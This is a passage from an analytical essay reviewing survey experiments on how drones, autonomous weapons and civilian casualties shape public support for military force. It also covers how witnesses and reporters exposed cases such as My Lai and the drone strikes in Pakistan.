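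If the two groups imagine different conflicts, a difference in their support may have nothing to do with the danger to soldiers. Random assignment does not solve this, because it makes the groups alike only before they read the story. The versions must also leave people with the same beliefs about everything except the feature under study, a condition researchers call information equivalence. Ordinary polls have the same problem, including the one that found more opposition to sending ground troops to Iran than to airstrikes.

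People may infer from the choice of drones or ground troops how dangerous the enemy is or how much the government cares about the outcome. To prevent this, McDonald and Walsh led people in three survey experiments to believe that the weather had determined which the United States would use. The greater support for attacks with drones was then no longer detectable.

This is the most serious evidence against the idea that safety for soldiers makes voters readier to use force. Ground troops were presumably still in more danger than drone operators, whatever the weather, and people seemed not to mind. But the weather story may have led readers to conclude that the mission could not be very dangerous for the troops, since the government was willing to let the weather determine whether it used drones or troops. In that case the correction would have removed some of the difference in perceived risk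 that the experiment was meant to study.

The correction also measures something narrower than what matters to a president, which is the overall effect of using drones on public support. Real governments choose drones for strategic reasons, and voters draw conclusions from the choice. If drones make an operation look small and limited, that may help a president win support for it even if voters give no thought to casualties. The original experiment is a better guide to this overall effect, while the weather experiments are better for judging whether the safety of soldiers causes it.

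Some research has found a larger effect. *Prone to Drone*, a dissertation based on experiments with different amounts and types of risk, concludes that people see drones as less risky than ground forces and that this raises their support for military action. Comparing drones with ground forces can support that conclusion only if people imagine the same conflict in both cases.

### Evidence from Italy, Poland and Germany

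Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, used the Yemen story in a 2022 survey of 5,485 people, with two Italian samples, one Polish and one German. They replaced the United States with the respondent's own country. One group read only that drones would carry out the attack, while another also read that no military personnel would be at risk. Walsh and Schulzke had combined these two details.

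On the seven-point scale, average support was 3.77 for paratroopers, 4.00 for drones, and 4.06 for drones with an added sentence about soldiers' safety. The 0.23 gap between paratroopers and drones is statistically significant but small, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. The added sentence raised support by only 0.06. A reminder that drone strikes have often killed civilians had a much larger effect, lowering support by more than a point.

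Alparone and colleagues concluded that telling people about the reduced risk to soldiers does not significantly increase their support for force. People may still care about the risk, because most probably already know that a drone has no pilot on board and so may have learned nothing new. A better test would compare support for using drones that put soldiers in danger, such as short-range ones that a crew must launch from near the front, with support for using drones flown from another continent.

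The results also varied by country. Much of the preference for drones came from Poland, which borders Ukraine, and some came from the second Italian sample. Neither the German sample nor the first Italian one, which included too many young people, showed a significant difference. Germany has argued for years about whether to arm its drones, which may have made them less attractive there.

The gap between drones and paratroopers was small, about 0.11 standard deviations. An experiment would need around 1,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and Walsh and Schulzke had about 330 in each group of their YouGov sample. Smaller experiments that find no difference therefore cannot rule out an effect of the size found in Europe, though they can rule out one large enough to turn an unpopular war into a popular one.

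All these experiments measure support for an attack before anybody has died in it. Support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam started high and fell later, after soldiers had died. A war fought with drones might begin with no more support than a ground war but keep it longer, because no soldiers' deaths would reduce it. This could be the main way that removing the risk to soldiers weakens restraint, and an experiment that describes a single planned attack cannot detect it.

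### Whether dislike of autonomous weapons offsets their safety

People are more suspicious of autonomous weapons than of drones. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, published in Security Studies in 2023, cites a survey in which about 55 percent of American adults opposed autonomous weapons and a set of polls in several countries in which about 61 percent did. Pollsters usually ask about the weapons in the abstract. Some opponents may just dislike war, and others might answer differently if they knew what the military would use instead.

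The experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* gave 999 Americans a choice between two drones, one remote-controlled and one autonomous, that a commander could send in a counterinsurgency operation with a United Nations mandate. The scenario varied in how likely each drone was to strike the wrong target and in whether it mentioned that officers would be responsible for civilian deaths. Neither drone put a pilot in danger, so people's answers reflect their views of autonomy itself.

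Most people initially preferred the remote-controlled drone, but opinion moved quickly toward the autonomous one when it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Mentioning the officers' responsibility made no detectable difference. The researchers found only limited evidence that people opposed the weapon because they thought being killed by a machine violates human dignity. Much of the opposition therefore seems to depend on a belief that machines make more mistakes, and could fade if people came to believe they make fewer.

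People in the experiment were told the error rates, but in a real war they would have to rely largely on the armed forces for these. The armed forces would have an interest in making the weapon look accurate, so a government could overcome much of the public's dislike of it with a claim that few voters can check.

Accuracy also matters to people outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The researchers also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, because they suspected that earlier experiments had exaggerated support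 by using terrorists as the target. The type of enemy made no significant difference. This eases that concern somewhat for the autonomous weapon studies, but less for the drone studies, since Walsh and Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to attack terrorist bases than to restrain a foreign state.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, studied a wider range of military AI. In January 2026, the month before the Iran war began, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate they found six uses. The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three of the uses were lethal and three were not, and within each set the AI had progressively more control:

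| Role of the AI | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Analyzes satellite images to find supply routes | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Makes recommendations during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack, using live data |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

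Support was lower for lethal uses and for uses that gave the AI more control. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating was below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom. People who thought AI was good for society were the most supportive of its military use, followed by people with hawkish views. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous lethal weapon. It did not lead people to reject target-finding software, the kind of military AI that the United States used most heavily against Iran.

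The six uses differ in more than lethality and control, so information equivalence is a problem here too. People may have been judging the purpose of each use, such as helping soldiers evacuate or jamming an enemy's radios. The fully autonomous weapon was also described as a "defense system" that destroyed "enemy units on the battlefield", and the description didn't mention civilians or possible errors. People might have supported an autonomous weapon less if it were hunting suspects in a city.

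There is good evidence that people can dislike a weapon for reasons other than its results. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a January 2023 study in which 1,046 American adults judged strikes that varied in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian casualties. Casualties mattered most, but the type of weapon had its own effect. People preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often chose a strike with a more acceptable weapon over one that was more effective or would kill fewer people. The study did not include drones or autonomous weapons, so where they would rank is unknown.

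None of these four studies asked people to choose between sending soldiers into danger and sending an autonomous weapon in their place, so they do not show whether dislike of the weapon outweighs the appeal of keeping soldiers safe. Most likely it does, but only while people think the machine is more prone to error. The appeal of safety looks small in the drone experiments, so even a modest dislike could cancel it. But the dislike faded quickly when people heard that the machine was slightly more accurate, whereas the stigma attached to nuclear or chemical weapons seems much harder to shift. An experiment could settle the question by varying both the danger to soldiers and the weapon's error rate, with infantry as one of the options.

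### How officials and experts respond

Public opinion affects decisions only if leaders pay attention to it. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which polling data changed the views of senior politicians and public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force. Leaders can also respond to the lower risk to soldiers without any change in public opinion.

In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, surveyed people closer to these decisions. Its 656 experts were not a random sample, but 48 percent had served in the military and 46 percent had worked with drones. CNAS also surveyed 259 Americans and 263 Indians on Mechanical Turk. All respondents considered a territorial dispute, and half read about drones and half about piloted aircraft.

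According to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, all three groups surveyed were more willing to send drones into a disputed area than piloted aircraft. The difference was smaller among experts than among the American public, but still statistically significant. Among the American public, 72 percent would shoot down an enemy drone, compared with 45 percent for a piloted plane. If the enemy shot down one of their country's piloted aircraft, 64 percent would respond by attacking the next enemy plane, but only 23 percent would do so if the enemy shot down a drone. The experts' answers to this last question were very similar.

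Walsh and Schulzke found no significant difference between drones and piloted aircraft, but their scenario put pilots at much less risk than the CNAS one. CNAS told respondents that the aircraft had a 50 percent chance of being shot down, whereas the militants in the Yemen story probably could not hit an airplane. People seem to prefer drones when a pilot would be in real danger and to care little when the pilot would be safe. If so, drones would increase support most against enemies with good air defenses, though those enemies could also shoot down slow drones most easily.

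In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead states to use force more often but make each clash less likely to escalate. He had tested the idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2018) by having national security professionals play through similar crises with and without drones. In a passage that Schleusener quotes, he writes that reduced risks "can lower the threshold for dispatching forces" and create a moral hazard for decision makers. Walsh and Schulzke did not find this effect among voters.

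Recent events fit the pattern. In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down the drones Russia sent into their territory, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

In a review of Lin-Greenberg's book, Alnajar objects that its evidence covers one incident at a time while its policy advice concerns whole conflicts. The book draws on historical cases, seven survey experiments and wargames with 28 mid-career professionals. In one survey, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian-made drone than an equally threatening piloted jet. But Lin-Greenberg does not work out whether more frequent and milder clashes add up to more violence or less. If drones doubled the number of clashes between two states from 10 to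 20 and halved the chance that each would escalate from 20 percent to 10, the states would still have two serious escalations on average.

The finding about restraint is also limited to what a government does after losing a drone, which leaves no family bereaved. When a drone's missile kills people on the ground, the other side has deaths to avenge, just as it would after an attack by a piloted aircraft.

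### Whether states with drones use force more often

Forty states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, and the number of armed groups that had launched a drone attack rose from six to 91, according to figures that Schwartz, Chin and Bartos cite. They argue that drones are making conflicts longer and deadlier, and outside intervention more likely. But counts of drone users cannot show whether states use more force in total, because a drone strike may be an additional attack or may replace a bombing raid or commando mission.

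The American record is similarly ambiguous. Barack Obama came to office promising to withdraw troops from Iraq, yet drone strikes outside conventional war zones rose dramatically during his first term. A supporter of the moral hazard argument would say that drones let him attack in places where he would never have sent soldiers. A defender of the policy could reply that without drones he would have sent piloted aircraft or commandos after al Qaeda. Deciding between them requires knowing what Obama would have done without drones, which nobody can observe.

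Comparing states that have armed drones with states that do not suffers from selection bias, because states do not acquire drones at random. Poland became more eager to arm its drones after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. If Poland used force more often in the next few years, the threat from Russia could explain both the purchase and the fighting. Governments planning a campaign also have the most reason to buy weapons for it. In either case, drone owners would use more force than other states even if drones had no effect on their decisions.

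Suppose a country carries out 10 strikes a year against insurgents before it buys drones and 30 a year afterward, while a neighbor without drones faces the same insurgency and goes from 10 strikes to 25. If the two countries faced equal threats, the drones added about five of the 20 extra strikes, and the rest would have happened anyway. But if the first country bought drones because it expected worse attacks than its neighbor did, the true effect could be zero.

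Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, used a more elaborate version of this comparison on data from 18 countries. Their method, two-way fixed effects, removes lasting differences between countries and changes that affect all countries in the same year. They found that armed drone programs were associated with significant reductions in terrorism. They did not measure how often governments used force, so their result does not test the moral hazard argument. The same method could be applied to military operations, but it would not account for a threat that grew in one country while it was buying drones.

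A more convincing study would look for states that obtained drones for reasons unrelated to their own conflicts. Turkey, China and Iran now make and export armed drones, and a new supplier can sell them to governments that had long wanted them but could not get them. Researchers could compare those governments with similar ones that a supplier had turned down. They would have to count every kind of attack, including raids and piloted airstrikes, to see whether drones increased the total or only replaced other weapons. The comparison could still be biased, because suppliers may sell most readily to allies already at war.

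## How voters respond to civilian deaths abroad

Drone and missile strikes kill people abroad even when nobody on the attacker's side dies. If voters in the attacking country object to those deaths, they can restrain their government even when its own soldiers are safe.

Opinion polls suggest that voters object to civilian deaths abroad, but the polls are hard to trust. Johns and Davies (2019), in *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action*, cite a collection of polls in which mentioning civilian casualties lowered support for war by about ten percentage points. They also cite an experiment by Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler in which adding "if it resulted in 2,000 civilian deaths" to the question lowered support by 17 points. People without a firm opinion may say no simply because the wording gives them a reason to. Johns and Davies tried to avoid this by mentioning the deaths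 as one detail among several in longer stories.

### Four experiments with death tolls

In early 2010, about 2,000 Americans and 2,600 Britons read stories in which their own government was considering air strikes. In one story, an unnamed country was secretly developing nuclear weapons to use against its neighbors. Some respondents read a military expert's estimate that bombing its factories would kill about 100 civilians, others read an estimate of about 3,000, and others saw no estimate. Another story concerned Iran's Bushehr nuclear facility, with estimates ranging from 50 to 50,000 deaths. People rated their support for the strikes from 0 to 6. The table shows how much each estimate changed average support.

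| Story | Deaths compared | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed country | 100 instead of no estimate | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| Unnamed country | 3,000 instead of no estimate | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Iran | 500 instead of 50 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Iran | 5,000 instead of 50 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| Iran | 50,000 instead of 50 | −0.36 | −0.52 |

All the changes are negative, although the British response to 100 deaths is too small to distinguish from zero. They are also modest. The largest, 0.52 points for 50,000 deaths, is equivalent to about half of the respondents moving down one step on the scale. Americans were 0.39 points more supportive of bombing a mainly Muslim country than a mainly Christian one, a bigger difference than 3,000 deaths made. But a given death toll lowered their support by about the same amount whatever the country's main religion, so they did not discount the deaths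 of Muslims.

In the American sample, two-thirds of the fall in the Iran story came between 50 and 500 deaths, and the increase from 500 to 5,000 added almost nothing. If real opinion works this way, the political difference between a campaign that killed 50 people and one that killed 500 is much larger than the difference between 500 and 5,000. Each American estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, so I would not rely heavily on the exact shape of the curve.

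Expected success did not make people more tolerant of civilian deaths, although Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler had found that it makes them more tolerant of soldiers' deaths. Strikes that would delay Iran's program by ten years were somewhat more popular than strikes that would delay it by one, but civilian deaths lowered support for both by about the same amount.

Another of the experiments, run only in Britain, compared the effects of civilian and military deaths. In its scenario, the Ministry of Defence expected an intervention to kill between 5 and 5,000 people, either British service personnel or civilians in the other country. Based on Johns and Davies's coefficients, support fell by about 0.27 points for each tenfold rise in British deaths and about 0.15 points for each tenfold rise in civilian deaths. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. At 5 or 10 deaths, support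 did not depend on who died.

### Whether pictures and personal stories restrain war

Psychologists have found that people often respond more strongly to one identifiable victim than to a statistic. This suggests that photographs and personal stories should restrain war better than death tolls. Johns and Davies also expected this and were surprised by their results.

The Iran story called the expected dead "civilian casualties" in one version and "ordinary Iranians" in another. Some British respondents instead read about "innocent people", with or without the addition that many would be women and children. None of these phrases changed average support significantly. The wording that mentioned women and children was estimated to lower support by 0.06 points, with a standard error of 0.09, so its true effect could still be about as large as that of raising the toll from 50 to 500.

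In a further experiment with stronger material, 1,910 Britons read a newspaper report of a British air strike in the Middle East that had killed either 10 or 100 civilians. The report told the story of one victim: a 35-year-old man, a 35-year-old woman or a two-year-old boy. Some people saw no photograph, some saw a photograph of the victim healthy before the strike, and others saw one of the victim lying injured.

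People rated the strike 0.33 points less justifiable when it killed 100 people instead of 10. Neither photograph changed that rating by more than 0.03 points. A woman's death made people more uncomfortable than a man's, but it did not make the strike seem less justifiable. People who saw a photograph of a healthy victim felt less uncomfortable than those who saw no photograph.

These results count against the idea that pictures restrain war by upsetting people. Adding a photograph to a personal story made little difference, but every version of the report contained a story, so the experiment doesn't show whether the story itself had more effect than a number alone would have. One photograph in a survey is also a weak substitute for images that lead the news for weeks.

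Everyone in the experiment learned the death toll, with or without a photograph, so it could not detect whether photographs reduce support for a war by making deaths known. Outside a survey, a photograph may be the reason an editor runs the story, or proof that an army cannot deny. It could therefore reduce support even if it stirs no extra sympathy.

### Abu Ghraib and the Amiriyah bunker

The best-known evidence for the power of images comes from Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. CBS broadcast photographs of the abuse in the spring of 2004, and support for the war then fell sharply. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* quotes scholars who call this "one of the sharpest drops in wartime approval rates" in half a century. Erik Voeten and Paul Brewer found a statistically significant fall in both support for the war and approval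 of President Bush's handling of it.

The military had announced an investigation into the abuse of detainees in January 2004, but few people noticed until the photographs appeared, which fits the idea that images work as proof. But heavy fighting, including a battle for Fallujah, had also made April 2004 the deadliest month of the war so far for American troops, and a national poll cannot separate the effect of the photographs from the effect of those deaths. In a comment on Mystery Pollster's *Iraq the Vote* (2005), Brewer wrote that events and casualties explained a good deal of the variation in whether people thought the war was succeeding, but not much of the variation in support for it.

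In an earlier case, by contrast, civilian deaths did not measurably reduce American support for a war. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. In one poll, 92 percent of Americans had heard about the bombing. The experiments suggest that an ordinary poll could easily miss the effect of such deaths on support. In them, several hundred deaths lowered American support by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and many people who move down one point still support the war.

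The two cases also differ in what people could believe about intent. American officials could describe the Amiriyah bombing as a mistake because they said the bunker was a military command post, but they could not say the same of soldiers posing beside naked prisoners.

### Intent and responsibility

Stephen Roblin, in the Cornell dissertation that Inkstick describes, makes intent central to his explanation of Abu Ghraib. He argues that people judge their own military by the same innate moral intuitions they use when a bystander gets hurt in ordinary life. He contrasts this with three other accounts, in which Americans apply international law they have absorbed, care only about winning and protecting their troops, or discount anyone outside their own group. In his six survey experiments, support for force was highest when civilian deaths were accidental, lower when they were foreseeable and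 lowest when they were intentional. Some concern for civilians remained even when the strike was effective.

In an August 2014 experiment described by OpenGlobalRights, a large sample of Americans chose between two air strikes on a Taliban chemical weapons facility. The small strike had a 45 percent chance of destroying it and would kill 20 Afghan villagers, while the large one had a 90 percent chance and would kill 500. Nearly two-thirds preferred the large strike even when it would deliberately hit homes to frighten other villages, and this targeting did not reduce its support. The threat of chemical weapons may have outweighed any objection to deliberately targeting civilians. Respondents also had to choose one of the strikes, so they could not express disapproval by rejecting both.

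Roblin is probably right that few people reason from the law itself. *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, by Dill and Schubiger, reports a 2017 survey of 3,000 Americans. Of these, 22 percent had never heard of the laws of war, and another 45 percent knew they existed but not what they required. Even so, respondents' choices followed some of the main rules. They preferred military targets to civilian ones and attacks that killed fewer civilians, and mostly ignored whether the civilians were helping the enemy. Dill and Schubiger suggest that people may have picked up these standards from years of public debate about the law. Surveys of adults cannot show whether such intuitions are innate or learned.

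People may also object to civilian deaths for practical reasons. Walsh and Schulzke, whose book has a chapter on the public's sensitivity to civilian harm, point out that insurgents use these deaths to persuade the population that the authorities are indiscriminate and unjust. A voter who cared only about winning could oppose a careless strike for that reason.

If intent does matter, automation could soften the political effect of a civilian death. A strike on the wrong house because of a software error looks like an accident, even if commanders knew the software would make some errors. Researchers are beginning to study such cases. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, an experiment presented in April 2026, examines how a sense of threat affects Americans' judgments of moral responsibility for civilian casualties in AI-enabled warfare.

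People can hold a country more or less responsible for the same civilian death depending on whether it acts alone. In *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (Texas National Security Review, 2022), 555 Americans read about a drone strike that killed a terrorist and one civilian. They rated its moral legitimacy at 6.2 out of 10 on average. The rating was nearly a point higher when the attacking country used drones only as a battlefield tactic and let its allies approve strikes than when it acted alone. Acting alone also raised the country's perceived responsibility for the civilian's death by almost half a point.

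So a government might reduce the blame for a death by having allies approve the strike, whether or not their review protects anyone. The comparison between tactical and strategic use is less clear, because the country that used drones strategically also had the world's largest drone fleet and bases across the globe, and respondents may have been judging the United States. Every version had one civilian death, so the study cannot show whether allied approval would also reduce blame for a strike that killed fifty.

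News of civilian deaths can increase support for taking part in a war if the other side caused them. In *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement*, Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024) gave some Americans an illustrated article about Russian attacks that had killed or injured over 100,000 Ukrainian civilians. Their support for American aid to Ukraine was 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of people who read a general article about the war. The effect was 0.18 points in a nationally representative sample. In another experiment, civilian casualties raised support more than the same number of military casualties.

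In the final experiment by Kraitzman and colleagues, 300 people considered invented wars between an American ally and an adversary. Their likelihood of supporting more aid to the ally rose by about 40 percentage points as its civilian casualties went from none to 100,000. Casualties among the adversary's civilians had no significant effect. People who felt more empathy also supported aid more, but the researchers did not vary empathy directly, so it may not be the cause. The experiments show that civilian deaths have no fixed political effect. A photograph of a ruined apartment block could turn Americans against a war if an American missile hit the building, or toward one if the missile was Russian, so who caused the deaths matters as much as how many people died.

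### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

Commanders can often protect their soldiers by accepting more danger to civilians, for example by shelling a building instead of searching it. Most of the experiments above let people object to civilian deaths without giving anything up. People show much less concern for civilians in studies that make them choose between protecting civilians and protecting soldiers.

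*Not Just a War Theory* reports that most Americans would risk some soldiers' lives to save a larger number of foreign civilians, but strongly favor their own side. OpenGlobalRights gives the paper's figures, which come from another of the 2014 experiments. In it, American forces could destroy a Taliban laboratory with artillery, killing 200 Afghan civilians, or attack house by house, killing no civilians but losing soldiers. If the assault would kill 5 American soldiers, 50.5 percent of respondents preferred it. About half were therefore willing to accept the deaths of 40 Afghan civilians for each American soldier saved. If the assault would kill 50 soldiers, nearly three-quarters preferred the artillery.

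Dill and Schubiger found what looks like an even steeper discount. Their respondents chose between two war strategies at a time, which differed in likely casualties, cost and chance of success. Three million foreign civilian casualties made people about 20 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy. American military casualties had roughly the same effect at 20,000, a number 150 times smaller.

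However, the ratio depends partly on the casualty figures respondents were shown. Civilian casualties ranged from 3,000 to 3 million and American ones from 200 to 200,000. Each tenfold increase in civilian casualties lowered the chance of choosing a strategy by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 11 for American casualties. Measured the same way, soldiers' deaths in the British experiment also had somewhat less than twice the effect of civilians' deaths. People seem to react to whether a toll sounds large for its kind, rather than weigh one life against another at a fixed rate.

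*Inconstant Care*, by Janina Dill, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, compares views on this trade-off in the United States, Britain and Israel. According to *New Article* (2022), from the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, Israelis were significantly more likely to put their own forces' safety ahead of foreign civilians. People were also more likely to do so if they were more nationalistic or believed that soldiers had not agreed to risk their lives. Israel drafts its soldiers, while the other two countries rely on volunteers. Kant expected citizens who had to fight to be careful about going to war, but once a war has begun, conscription may make them more willing to shift the danger onto foreigners.

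Remote strikes remove this trade-off, at least for a single attack. Dill and Schubiger also asked respondents to choose between planned air strikes, and left out American casualties because such strikes put few soldiers at risk. An attack expected to kill over 2,000 civilians was 31 points less likely to be chosen than one expected to kill two at most. Raising the attack's contribution to victory from insignificant to crucial made only a 20-point difference. People may therefore have more sympathy for civilians when their own soldiers are safe, a possibility that proponents of the moral hazard argument tend to overlook. But the respondents were choosing between attacks in a war that had already started, so their preference for attacks that kill fewer civilians doesn't show that they would oppose the war.

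### When nobody agrees on the toll

In all these experiments, people learn the number of deaths from a source they have little reason to doubt, just before giving their opinion. Johns and Davies accept that they measured how much civilian deaths could affect support, not how much they do in actual wars. They also examined coverage of Iraq in The New York Times and The Washington Post from 2003 to 2011. The newspapers mentioned civilian casualties almost as often as military ones, and more often by the end of the period. But the reports had less detail, and the number of deaths, which affected opinion most in the experiments, was often disputed or missing.

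Suppose a strike kills 500 civilians, and learning this lowers Americans' support by an average of 0.24 points, as in the Iran story. If 40 percent of the public hears the figure and half of them believe it, average support falls by only about 0.05 points. Real deaths may therefore reduce support far less than the experiments imply, even if people care about them just as much.

When a government offers its own casualty figures, voters who trust it can easily disbelieve reports of civilian deaths and see nothing to object to. After Amnesty International reported in March 2019 that American air strikes in Somalia had caused civilian casualties, the Pentagon replied that 110 strikes since June 2017 had killed 800 members of the armed group al-Shabab and no civilians, according to Peace Science Digest's *More Civilian Casualties, Less Support for Military Action*.

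Party and nationality affect both what people believe and what they will accept. Eric Larson and Bogdan Savych of RAND, an American research organization, found that people who thought the military was doing too little to protect civilians were less likely to support its wars. But opposing a war could easily lead people to that belief. People's estimates of how many civilians had died were not significantly related to their support. PsyPost describes six studies of Americans and Israelis in which right-leaning participants accepted more civilian deaths than others did. Pew Research Center's *Israelis, Palestinians, Americans See War in Iran Differently* found that the three publics disagreed about which countries were doing enough to protect civilians.

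Voters also learn of civilian deaths late. The New York Times published its investigation of civilian deaths in the American air wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan in 2021, drawing on more than 1,300 military documents and visits to dozens of strike sites. By then American troops had left Afghanistan, and voters could no longer withdraw their support from that war. The investigation still influenced officials, and the next year Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defense, ordered new measures to reduce and investigate civilian harm.

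## Who witnesses a remote strike and how their accounts reach the public

Outsiders may first learn of a death in a remote strike from a neighbor of the person killed, a video analyst on another continent, or an investigator who has never visited the country.

| Witness | Can often establish | Often cannot establish | What may keep them silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors and neighbors | Who died and what they were doing | Who attacked, and why | Injury, fear, no telephone or internet |
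| Soldiers on the ground | Who fired, and whether anyone resisted | The intelligence behind the operation | Loyalty, complicity, fear of punishment |
| Drone crews and video analysts | Movements before the strike, the moment of impact | Names, conversations, people indoors | Secrecy laws |
| Local reporters | Names, funerals, weapon fragments | The attacker's reasons | Threats, arrest, death |
| Foreign reporters | The same, plus official replies | Events in places they cannot enter | Closed borders, compulsory escorts |
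| Investigators using images and footage | Place, time and damage | Who was inside a building | Withheld images, blackouts, fakes |

A neighbor may know that the man in a targeted car was an aid worker or a fighter's cousin, which a camera can't show. But a drone may fly too high for people below to identify it, and neighbors may hide a fighter's presence out of sympathy or fear. The most reliable accounts combine testimony from independent witnesses.

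### What soldiers on the ground did at My Lai

On March 16, 1968, American soldiers killed 504 unarmed people in the South Vietnamese villages of My Lai. History News Network's *The Whistleblowers of the My Lai Massacre* describes how three other Americans saw the killing from a small helicopter and intervened. The pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed near a ditch full of bodies and argued with the lieutenant in charge. He later landed between a squad of soldiers and villagers running for a bunker. He told his crew to shoot any American who opened fire, coaxed nine people out, and had another helicopter fly them to safety. His report at headquarters led the command to order a cease-fire shortly before noon, which probably saved hundreds of lives.

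The division then hid what had happened. Military rules required a formal investigation of any suspected war crime, but the commander ordered an informal one, which ended within days and found nothing. The division also gave Thompson's crew medals for rescuing children from a crossfire that never happened. Thompson and his gunner, Larry Colburn, later said the signatures on the supporting witness statements were forged.

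The public learned of the massacre about twenty months later, largely because other soldiers talked. Ronald Ridenhour had not been at My Lai, but Time reported that he kept hearing about it from friends who had. According to The Ridenhour Prizes, he sought out witnesses while still in Vietnam. In March 1969 he sent their accounts to President Nixon, the defense secretary and members of Congress. The reporter Seymour Hersh broke the story that November.

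Ron Haeberle, an Army photographer, took the photographs of My Lai with his own camera instead of the Army's, so they escaped the usual oversight, according to Time's *My Lai at 50*. When he showed them to civic groups in Ohio, people refused to believe them. The Army objected that publishing them would prejudice the rights of the accused, according to the Plain Dealer's *Don’t Use Photos, Army Urges* (1969), but the newspaper printed them anyway. Haeberle had also photographed soldiers in the act of killing, but he admitted forty years later that he had destroyed those pictures (Theiss, 2009, *My Lai photographer Ron Haeberle admits he destroyed pictures of soldiers*).

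My Lai is mixed evidence for the value of having soldiers present. About 200 of them entered the villages, and few tried to stop the killing. Thompson faced death threats and accusations of treason for speaking up. But with so many people involved, the division could not keep the massacre secret once a few of them talked.

When no soldiers are near a remote strike, nobody on the attacker's side can see the victims up close, help the wounded, or bring home private photographs. Remote strikes do not necessarily kill more civilians as a result. A drone operator is not frightened or angry in the way an infantryman may be, and nobody can commit a massacre like My Lai from a control room. Artillery and bombers also killed many Vietnamese civilians with no Americans nearby, so attacks without these witnesses began long before drones.

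### What drone crews see

Drone crews are a partial exception, because they may watch a target for hours and keep watching after the missile lands, while a bomber pilot usually sees much less. Drone cameras also produce a recording that investigators can replay after a soldier's memory has faded.

The recording has no sound, however, and shows nothing under a roof. Viewers also have to interpret it. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for more than four hours. Analysts in Florida reported possible children, but the crew was skeptical. Helicopters then attacked the convoy and killed as many as 23 civilians. The public can read what the crew said because the Los Angeles Times obtained a transcript through a request under the US Freedom of Information Act.

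A crew member can object over the radio, much as Thompson objected in person, but can be imprisoned for disclosing classified information to the public. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter classified documents about drone strikes, and in 2021 a court sentenced him to 45 months in prison. When The New York Times published its investigation of the American air wars later that year, activists quoted by Common Dreams (2021) complained that Hale had exposed the problem years earlier and been imprisoned for it.

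The only surviving witnesses to a strike at sea may be the people watching it on video. On September 2, 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the government said was carrying drugs. President Trump published a short clip of the attack that day, but The Washington Post did not report until late November that a second strike had killed two people who survived the first. Reporters had no neighbors to interview or ruins to visit, so the public depended on officials who were willing to talk.

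### How reporters covered Pakistan and Yemen

The CIA secretly ran the drone campaign in Pakistan, mostly in tribal areas on the Afghan border. Foreign reporters needed official permission to go there, and it often came with an army escort. News organizations relied instead on stringers, local freelancers who telephoned residents and officials after a strike. Pakistani intelligence officers would give the number of "militants" killed on condition of anonymity. American officials, who could not openly discuss the program, also spoke anonymously. A news agency would report the number in a brief story, and newspapers around the world would repeat it.

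Describing the dead as "militants" obscured a dispute about who counted as one. The New York Times reported in May 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved otherwise after their deaths. The United States also carried out "signature strikes" against unidentified people whose behavior looked suspicious. In those cases, officials might not have known the identities of the people they called militants.

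In 2012 the Associated Press investigated ten of the deadliest strikes, and its reporter spoke to about 80 villagers. They said the strikes had killed at least 194 people, of whom 138 were militants and 56 were civilians or tribal police. Thirty-eight of those 56 died in one attack on a meeting in March 2011, which anonymous American officials had described as a gathering of terrorists. The villagers agreed with officials that most of the dead were militants, but contradicted them about the deadliest mistake. Fear of the Taliban may have affected some answers, though it would not obviously have led villagers to report so many dead militants. Estimates of the death toll for the whole campaign differ far more widely.

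Local reporters took great risks to establish who had carried out a strike. In December 2005 Pakistan's government said an al Qaeda commander had died when explosives in a house blew up. Hayatullah Khan, a reporter from the area, photographed pieces of an American Hellfire missile at the house. Gunmen abducted him days later, and he was found dead in June 2006.

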